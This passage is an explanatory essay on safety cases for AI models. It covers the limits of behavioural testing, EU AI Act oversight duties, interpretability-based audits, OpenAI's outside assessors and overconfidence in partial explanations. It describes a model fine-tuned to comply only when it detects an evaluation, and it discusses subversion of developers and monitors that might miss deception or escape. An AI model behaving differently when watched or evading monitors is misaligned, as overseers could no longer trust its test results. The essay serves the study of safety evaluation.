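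In Anthropic's published assessments, evidence from activations has been most informative when it cast doubt on a good result. For example, the steering experiment cast doubt on Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean test record. An internal finding can therefore be valuable to a safety case without proving that the model is safe.

A safety case also needs consequences if it fails. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted by thezvi, objects that in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. The danger is that a developer may respond to a weak safety case by improving the document while the model keeps running.

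### What behavioural tests cannot settle

There is a theoretical argument for including internal evidence in a safety case. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats alignment as something an evaluator has to infer from data. Each hypothesis $\theta$ about what a model is really like predicts how often each possible set of test results $D$ will occur. If two hypotheses satisfy

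$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

for every $D$ that the test can produce, no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

Suppose one model always follows the rules, while another follows them only when something in the prompt suggests a test. If every test contains such a sign, the two models produce the same results, and repeating the tests won't distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro built an example of the second kind by fine-tuning a small Llama model. It complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the same intention was only implicit. The example shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but not how common such models are.

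Santos-Grueiro says that behavioural tests can still reveal specific failures and measure compliance under the conditions tested, and that the impossibility result depends on stated assumptions, including that the model can detect signs of evaluation. Some evidence from practice is reassuring. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that scored better on an evaluation also tended to behave better in production. Models that often reasoned about the test itself were more likely to respect warnings in production than in comparable tests.

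Santos-Grueiro argues that distinguishing such models would require information beyond inputs and outputs, but does not show that any existing interpretability method provides it. The weights of the two models in the example must differ somewhere, so the information exists, but an evaluator still has to find the difference and understand what it does. A probe tested only on prompts that look like evaluations could fail in the same way as the behavioural tests.

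Observing a model in use avoids part of the problem, because the evaluator examines the behaviour that matters. But before deployment, an operator has no such observations with which to judge whether the model is safe, and even later they can't rule out a failure whose trigger has not yet occurred.

### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to intervene or stop the system safely. The article also mentions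 automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover.

Article 14 does not expressly require white-box evidence. It says that overseers should be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. A provider might meet this duty with clear documentation, confidence scores that match the real error rate and training for staff. Reading activations could help but is not required, because an overseer can often understand what an output means for a decision without knowing which features produced that output.

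The law deals with the later links in the chain. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could comply without a probe, and even an excellent probe would not make up for having nobody entitled to stop the system. Regulators who want internal evidence would have to ask for it in another rule or standard.

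### Audits, certificates and insurance

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call for private institutions to demand internal evidence even where the law does not. They argue that auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers need evidence about what causes a model's behavior, and that mechanistic interpretability can supply it. To make this easier, developers would build models with separate modules, sparse connections and permanent logs that link each decision to the circuits involved.

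An auditor could use internal evidence to check whether a circuit for detecting bias activates equally reliably for different demographic groups. A certifier could repeat a standard set of interventions on each new version of the model to see whether the circuit still behaves the same way. An insurer could examine how robust the safety-critical circuits are and look for known patterns of deception.

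In the audit, a working circuit for detecting bias does not establish that the decision is unbiased, because another part of the model may influence the decision. An auditor could test for bias more directly by changing only the applicant's stated sex or ethnicity and checking whether the decision changes, as with hair colour in the patient files. This test does not require access to the model's activations.

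To set a premium, an insurer also has to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be. A circuit robustness score would help only if records showed that systems with better scores caused fewer losses, and researchers have not yet agreed on the scores. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of standard benchmarks is a weakness for audits, and that the tools, training and institutions for such oversight do not exist at scale. They also warn about "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny.

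Barez and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement over scores to researchers often judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct activations, but circuits by how well they account for behaviour. Auditors using different methods may therefore have no common scale. Certificates of fidelity can make one measurement statistically sound, but they don't establish what score is good enough for a hospital or a bank.

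Governments could also use their buying power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that US agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes work, and count a lack of understanding against a system when comparing bids. Agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability, but according to the memo, such a ranking is currently hard to define. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could start developing standard measures, though it says this may be premature. A poor measure could do harm, since vendors would compete to score well on it whether or not their systems became easier to control.

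Certifying the monitoring process would be more practical. An independent tester could insert staged misconduct into realistic traffic, count the alerts, and measure how long staff took to stop it. The test would cover the whole process and give a miss rate and a response time without requiring the model's weights. An insurer or regulator could repeat it after every update, though it would not explain why the monitor worked or show that the model itself was safe.

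### What outsiders are allowed to see and publish

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a step towards letting outsiders check its models' internals. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

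Apollo Research's assessment resembles a review of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Activations could add most to the fourth claim, because a model may not write down its reasoning.

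OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Readers may therefore have to trust Apollo's judgement on the points where they most want to see the data.

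thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Even so, this arrangement allows outsiders to examine things that an ordinary user never could. Its value for an operator will depend on whether the assessors can return after the model changes, since a four-month study of one set of checkpoints says little about the next.

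### Confidence that outruns the evidence

Even with better access, people could read too much into a partial explanation. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 sparse autoencoder features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contribute to deception, and concludes that the model is safer. The team could be wrong, because features with harmless-looking labels can also contribute to deception, and the team would have excluded them when choosing which features to examine.

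They also consider an analysis that covers only 30% of a model's computations. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model contains a deceptive mechanism, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the analysis would detect any such mechanism in the part it covers but finds none, the chance falls only to about 7%. Researchers rarely know what percentage they have covered.

Careful work on small models has had to be revised too. In 2023 researchers published an explanation of how small networks carry out group operations, the algebra tasks mentioned earlier. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account. An auditor with a few months to study a frontier model has a much harder task than these researchers, who could experiment freely on simple networks. A safety case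 that depends on one explanation has to allow for that explanation being revised in the same way.

Such errors are dangerous if they lead people to relax other safeguards. A developer who believes that a probe detects every escape might give agents more network access or keep fewer staff on call. If the probe then stops working after an update without anyone noticing, the other protections will already be weaker. Barez and colleagues recommend combining internal methods with behavioural safeguards, testing both against attackers, tracking their performance on live data, and designing systems to fall back on conservative responses when a safeguard fails. An operator would therefore decide in advance which permissions the model loses when the probe's error rate is no longer known.
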